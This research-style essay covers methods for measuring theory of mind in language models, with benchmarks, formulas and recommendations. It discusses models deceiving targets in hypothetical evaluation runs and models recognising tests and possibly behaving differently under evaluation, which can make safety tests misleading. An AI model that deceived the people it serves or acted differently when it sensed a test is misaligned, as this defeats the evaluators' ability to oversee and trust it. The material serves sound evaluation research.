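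A model's behaviour alone can't show both what it believes and what it wants. Smith and colleagues point out that knowing any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions helps to predict the third. Researchers who study animals can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, and so infer what it believes from what it does. With a language model, researchers are often unsure of both its beliefs and its desires. When the model truthfully tells Ben "Friday", it may have no wish to mislead him, or it may want to mislead him but think he already knows the answer.

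### Twelve deceptions in a hundred runs

A hypothetical example shows how much tracking failures can matter. An evaluator runs a scenario 100 times. The target never knows the relevant fact, but the model recognises this in only 40 runs. It deceives the target in 12 of those 40 runs and in none of the other 60.

| | Runs | Deceptions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recognises the target's ignorance** | 40 | 12 | 30% |
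| **Doesn't recognise it** | 60 | 0 | 0% |
| **All runs** | 100 | 12 | 12% |

The overall rate is the product of two things:

overall rate = share of runs with recognition × rate of deception given recognition

If a model recognises the target's ignorance in 40 of 100 runs and deceives in 30% of those, its overall deception rate is 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, or 12%. If a later version recognises the ignorance in 80 runs and still deceives in 30% of them, the overall rate will double to 24%. If a change makes the model worse at tracking, so that it recognises the ignorance in only 20 runs, the overall rate will fall to 6%, which would look like progress on honesty even though the model still deceives in 30% of the runs where it recognises the ignorance.

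The 30% figure is a better guide to what the model does when it sees an opportunity to deceive, but it rests on only 40 runs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%. Those runs also weren't chosen at random. For example, the model may have recognised the target's ignorance when it reasoned for longer, and longer reasoning may itself make deception more or less likely. If the model had recognised the target's ignorance in all 100 runs, it might have deceived in none of the other 60 or in all of them, so the rate could have been anything from 12% to 72%.

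The zero in the second row is also unrealistic. GPT-5 achieved 74 of Slater and colleagues' false-belief goals after failing the question version of the same task. An evaluator who counted only the tasks where it had answered every question correctly would exclude those 74 of its 350 successes. The question version used a separate story and required several correct answers, so failing it doesn't prove that GPT-5 misunderstood the task it went on to complete. A failed check therefore can't establish that deception was impossible.

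For these reasons, an evaluator should report both rates and the share of runs with recognition. The 12% still matters because it is how often the target was deceived. A control condition in which the target plainly knows the fact would also help. If the model makes the same false statement just as often in that condition, it probably isn't trying to mislead the target.

### Checking what the model understood

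To fill in a table like this, the evaluator has to find out what the model thought the target knew. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Aoshima and Akiyama, 2025) proposes starting with a baseline test of reading comprehension. If a model can't follow the story, its failure on a harder question is weak evidence about its theory of mind. The evaluator then asks what characters mean, and after that asks about false beliefs, including what the victim of a deception will do.

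Aoshima and Akiyama tried this on 11 small open-weight models. They scored each answer by the probability the model gave to the correct option out of two, so guessing would score 0.5. Llama 3 8B's reading score rose from 0.56 to 0.85 with further training after the initial word prediction, while its score on victims of deception fell from 0.36 to 0.20. The other four pairs of models showed the same pattern, though often more weakly. They conclude that none of the models showed the reasoning needed for scheming.

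The baseline doesn't quite support that conclusion. The reading questions come from different stories and cover details such as where a stethoscope was at the start. A model could answer them and still misunderstand the story about the victim. The victim questions come from SimpleToM, so a low score could also mean that a model inferred the victim was unaware but didn't use that inference. The researchers found no suitable dataset on the deceiver's side, so they tested whether models understand victims but not whether they can plan a deception.

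A check for a deception test should use the same scenario as the test. In the launch story, the evaluator would ask the model whether Ben was in the room, whether he has heard the new date, and whether he can open the minutes. Asking these questions before the test could create the recognition that the evaluator wants to measure. Gu and colleagues found that reminding a model of its own answer about a character's awareness greatly changed its later predictions.

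Asking about Ben afterwards has a different problem, because the answer may show only what the model works out when asked. Shkolnikov demonstrated this problem with a guessing game in which models had to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Asked later which one they had chosen, they gave answers spread across all ten. But every run had been identical up to that question, so no run could have contained its own secret choice. When the prompt had assigned a choice, the models reported it almost perfectly. Putting the question to a separate copy of the conversation keeps it from affecting the run, but the model still has to process a question that wasn't in the original.

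A model's beliefs can also change with the prompt. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They suggest that the first prompt may have changed what Gemini believed about itself, in which case it wasn't lying when it called itself Qwen. Similarly, a model that correctly says Ben is uninformed when it reads the story as an outsider may not believe this when it speaks as Chloe.

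Questioning a model is least reliable when it is deceiving someone, because it may give the evaluator a false answer too. Evaluators could read the model's activations instead, but Smith and colleagues warn that different kinds of deception may not share an internal mechanism, and that researchers can't validate a deception detector without examples they are confident are deceptive.

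## What tracking failures mean for theory-of-mind and situational-awareness evaluations

Theory-of-mind tests are meant to measure tracking itself, while in a deception test, tracking failures can distort the results. A score of 90% can mean quite different things depending on what the researchers wanted to learn.

### The same answers or the same method

Hu and colleagues think that researchers disagree about theory of mind in language models largely because they mean different things by it. When a person watches somebody act, they infer a mental state from the action. A model that reads about the same action does so too:

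person: *f*(action) = mental state

model: *g*(action) = mental state

Some researchers ask whether a model infers the same mental state for an agent as a person would, and others ask whether it uses the same procedure to do so. Most of the evidence for theory of mind in models, such as Kosinski's, concerns matching answers, while most of the evidence against it, such as Ullman's altered stories, concerns the procedure. Both can be right, because a model can reach the same answers as a person by a different procedure.

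Hu and colleagues describe a multiplication program that looks up answers in a table and adds the correct answer whenever it gets a problem wrong. Its score keeps rising, but it never learns to multiply. Retraining a language model on the stories it got wrong could have the same effect, as Ullman had warned. Hu and colleagues call this "training away" a test. They recommend testing openly available models, which stay fixed after release, although this leaves out the strongest models.

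Qwen2.5 14B can give the same answer as a person to a false-belief question, but it probably reaches that answer in a different way. In people, a brain region called the right temporoparietal junction responds much more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, though some researchers question how specific the region is. Sahin and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 14B handles both with largely the same attention heads.

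Hu and colleagues want evaluations to focus on the procedure a model uses, because theory of mind affects too many kinds of behaviour for anyone to test them all. But someone who wants to use a model has less reason to care whether its procedure is human. They need to know whether it keeps working when the situation changes. Researchers can check this with AGENT, a benchmark that Hu and colleagues recommend. They can train a model on scenes in which a character saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, then test it on scenes in which the shortcut is a hole in a barrier.

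### Predicting an opponent and beating one

A model can also correctly predict what someone will do and then fail to use the prediction. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2025) calls predicting others "literal" theory of mind and adapting to them "functional" theory of mind. It argues that most benchmarks are "broken" because those benchmarks measure only the literal kind. The paper says we can usually assume that a person who predicts what a partner will do also uses the prediction.

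Their simplest experiment is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always plays the same move. A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Riemer and colleagues measure how far a player falls short of the best possible play:

average loss per round = (points from the best play − points earned) / number of rounds

Against an opponent that always plays rock, the best play is always paper, which earns 1 point per round. Choosing at random earns 0 on average, so its average loss is 1 point per round. The researchers also asked each model to predict the opponent's next move, and calculated what its loss would have been if it had always played the move that beats its prediction.

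| | Correct predictions (%) | Average loss per round | Average loss if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple learning program** | 97 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| **Llama 2 70B** | 97 | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| **Llama 2 70B Chat** | 92 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| **Mixtral 8x7B Instruct** | 97 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| **DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 32B** | 64 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 70B predicted almost every move but played barely better than chance. Giving Llama 3 70B the opponent's actual next move didn't fully solve the problem either. It still lost 0.24 points per round, three times as much as the simple program.

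The last row shows the opposite pattern. The DeepSeek model, which reasons before it answers, played almost perfectly but predicted poorly. It did badly at both against a tit-for-tat opponent, which reacts to the other player, and lost 0.91 points per round. Riemer and colleagues conclude that neither ability implies the other.

The game is a poor test of tracking who knows what, though, because an opponent that always plays rock has no beliefs to track. A model can predict the next "rock" just by continuing the pattern, so the high prediction scores are weak evidence of theory of mind in any sense.

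Newer models also play much better. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested models including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 in 300-round games against 15 programs with exploitable habits. The strongest models won more often than the 411 people who had played the same programs. So the gap in Riemer's table applies to certain models, most of them now old, but it still shows that a prediction score can't replace a test of behaviour.

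Researchers don't all use "functional" in the same way, which makes scores hard to compare. In *DialToM*, Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026) use it for forecasting. They gave 14 models a description of a speaker's beliefs, desires and other mental states, without the conversation, and asked which of four continuations fitted it. Most models scored 80% or more when inferring mental states from a conversation, but on the forecasts many scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, although Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%. In Riemer's terms, both tasks are literal, because the model never has to adapt to anyone.

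### Why prediction is still worth measuring

One reply to Riemer and colleagues is that people often want only a prediction. A manager might ask a model who still has the old launch date and then decide for herself whom to call. Riemer and colleagues accept that a literal test is enough for such uses, but answer that people would usually find a recommended action helpful too, and that good predictions don't show whether a model is ready to act without supervision.

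Another reason to measure prediction separately is that a win rate combines pattern recognition, planning, opponent modelling and luck, as Wang and Liu (2025) point out in *Observer, Not Player*. They instead have a model watch a game and forecast it, so that the measure of its understanding of the players doesn't depend on how well it plays. Memory can also affect results. In *Readable Minds* (2026), poker-playing agents built detailed models of their opponents only when they had a memory that lasted between hands. An agent without such a memory might fail to adapt even if it could understand its opponents.

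An evaluator can't infer either of the two measurements from the other. The prediction matters most for a model that will give advice, but if the model will negotiate or run a project, the evaluator also has to watch what it does.

### What to report with a score

Evaluators should score questions about the same scenario together, as FANToM does in its strict score, so that a model can't earn half marks on the launch table by always answering "Friday". But a joint score falls as the set of questions grows, so evaluators should also report the number of questions in each set and the accuracy on single questions.

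Evaluations need to score explicit and applied questions separately, and also count the scenarios in which a model answers the explicit question correctly but the applied one incorrectly. That count matters for the view that models infer what others know but don't use it, and it can't be worked out from the two scores alone. If each scenario has one question of each type, and a model gets 80% of the explicit questions and 60% of the applied questions right, it could have answered only the explicit question correctly in anywhere from 20% to 40% of scenarios, depending on how the errors overlap.

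Over-attribution and under-attribution also need separate rates:

over-attribution rate = times the model credits an agent with information it lacks / all cases where the agent lacks it

under-attribution rate = times the model denies an agent information it has / all cases where the agent has it

If 90 of the 100 characters in a test missed the news, a model that always answers "doesn't know" scores 90%. Its over-attribution rate is 0%, but its under-attribution rate is 100% because it is wrong about all 10 characters who heard the news. SimpleToM's awareness questions can't measure under-attribution, because the main character is unaware in every story. Evaluators can make a similar split when models write a free-form record. Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, for example, counted omitted beliefs separately from unsupported ones.

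### Checking the answer key

Some wrong answers come from a reasonable reading that the test designers didn't consider. Hu and colleagues give an example from Shapira's altered stories. A new engineer finds a hard drive that contains audio files but is "confusingly" labeled "video files", and her boss tells her to ignore the label. The official answer is that she believes her boss. But "confusingly" hints that somebody is about to be confused, and a reader who takes the hint will get the question wrong without having lost track of what her boss told her.

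*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with people on general text-labelling tasks. In the more reliable datasets, the models' average agreement with a human labeller was about 0.89 when two other people agreed on the label, but 0.66 when they disagreed. If the same pattern holds for theory-of-mind questions, some of the gap between a model's score and 100% comes from questions that people would disagree on too.

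Removing disputed questions, however, limits what human accuracy on the rest can show. Yadav and colleagues kept only 54% of their forecasting questions after human checks, and an expert then answered 20 of the remaining questions correctly. This shows that the surviving questions are clear, but not that people can usually forecast a conversation from a list of mental states. An evaluator could instead report disputed questions as a separate group and accept any answer that careful readers can defend.

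Hu and colleagues also recommend naming the other skills a question requires and testing whether the model has them. For the transparent bag, these would include knowing what transparency means. They also recommend comparing models with people's measured scores instead of assuming that people answer every question correctly.

### What situational-awareness tests ask

A model may also notice that a theory-of-mind question is a test, as some models did in de Haan and colleagues' study. Recognising a test is part of *situational awareness*, a model's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances.

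The Situational Awareness Dataset (Laine et al., 2024) divides this knowledge into seven components. Its questions test, for example, whether a model can recognise its own text, predict its own behaviour, and tell whether a short excerpt comes from a test or from real use. Needham et al. (2025) built a larger test of that last ability, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated it with 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use. A model reads a transcript and answers up to five questions about whether it comes from an evaluation. The transcript's score is the share of answers that point to an evaluation. Each model is then rated by the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen transcript of real use, where guessing would give 0.5. This probability ranged from 0.76 to 0.89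 across the 12 models tested and was highest for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's model family, the newest model did best.

Li and colleagues chose the questions for each model from a pool of 20. Most of the 20 ask directly whether the conversation is a test or what its purpose is. Only one is about what someone else knows. It asks whether the requester seems "to already know what a good response would look like", but the requester's knowledge serves only as a clue that the conversation is a test, since testers often have an answer key. The researchers score whether the model recognises the test, and don't check whether it is right about what the requester knows.

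Two other methods also measure whether a model recognizes a test, but not what it thinks the tester has seen. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of six models and found that all six internally distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts remarks such as "this might be a test".

The results matter for safety because a model that behaves differently in tests can make those tests misleading. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of one model because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated. But recognising a test doesn't necessarily change how a model behaves. The same paper cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks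 about being tested had little effect on their behaviour.

### Recognising a test without knowing what the tester knows

A model can recognise a test from its style, without considering who has seen what. Li and colleagues found that which model wrote a transcript of real use explained 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcript seemed. Every model that judged the transcripts found those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use.

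Suppose an evaluator asks a model to summarize Chloe's minutes and a private note from Ana, which says that Ben was out of the room when she shared the new date. The model may correctly conclude that this is a test, but it still has to work out what the reader of the summary knows. The person who wrote the scenario has read the note, but a grader may have only the minutes and the summary. If the model assumes that anyone running a test has seen everything, it may leave out Ben's absence, and the grader won't learn that he still has the old date.

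Shi and colleagues distinguish three audiences for a model's output: the developers who train it, the evaluators who test it and the users it works for. Evaluators can differ in what they know, so a model can't tell what its reader knows just from knowing that a conversation is a test.

Conversely, a model may mistake the test for a real request and still work out that the reader hasn't seen Ana's note. Situational awareness and theory of mind may well both improve as models become more capable, but a high score on one can't replace a test of the other.

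### Testing what a model thinks its reader knows

A direct test would keep the scenario the same and change only what the reader has seen. The model has the minutes and Ana's note in both versions. The reader has both documents in one version but only the minutes in the other, where the prompt describes who received each document.

| What the evaluator asks | Reader has the note | Reader has only the minutes |
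|---|---|---|
| Does the reader know that Ben was out of the room? | Yes | No |
| Write the reader a short update on who needs a call. | Can mention Ben without explaining why | Should explain that Ben missed the news |
| Is this conversation a test? | Yes | Yes |

The model's answers in the first two rows should change between versions, but its answer in the last row should not. Together, the explicit question and the written update would also show whether the model uses what it infers about the reader. The evaluator should ask for the update in a separate run to avoid prompting that inference. It would also help to include versions in which the reader has information that the model lacks, because a model that assumes everyone shares its view would underestimate what the reader knows in those versions.

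The evaluator could also ask for a probability. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) includes a game in which a model predicts how confidently a partner will identify a target from a clue. Here, the model would estimate the chance that a reader of its update can say who still has the old date. People with the same documents would then try. A standard way to score such estimates is the Brier score:

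Brier score = average of (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a reader who succeeds and 0 for one who doesn't, and lower scores are better. If the model estimates a 90% chance of success and only half of the readers succeed, it scores 0.41, whereas an estimate of 50% would have scored 0.25. A model that often overestimates its readers' success probably fails to separate the information it has from the information they have.

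Research on tutoring comes closest to this kind of test, because a tutor has to estimate what a student knows. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026) argues that such an estimate should be judged by whether it changes what the tutor does. The privacy test by Ruzzetti and colleagues also changed only who would read a reply, though it mainly measured whether models kept a secret.

None of these studies measures test recognition and knowledge of the reader's view in the same model on the same scenario. Without that, researchers can't say how closely the two are related, or whether training that affects one also affects the other. There is also no human baseline for judging what an evaluator knows, and people taking an exam may often be wrong about that too.
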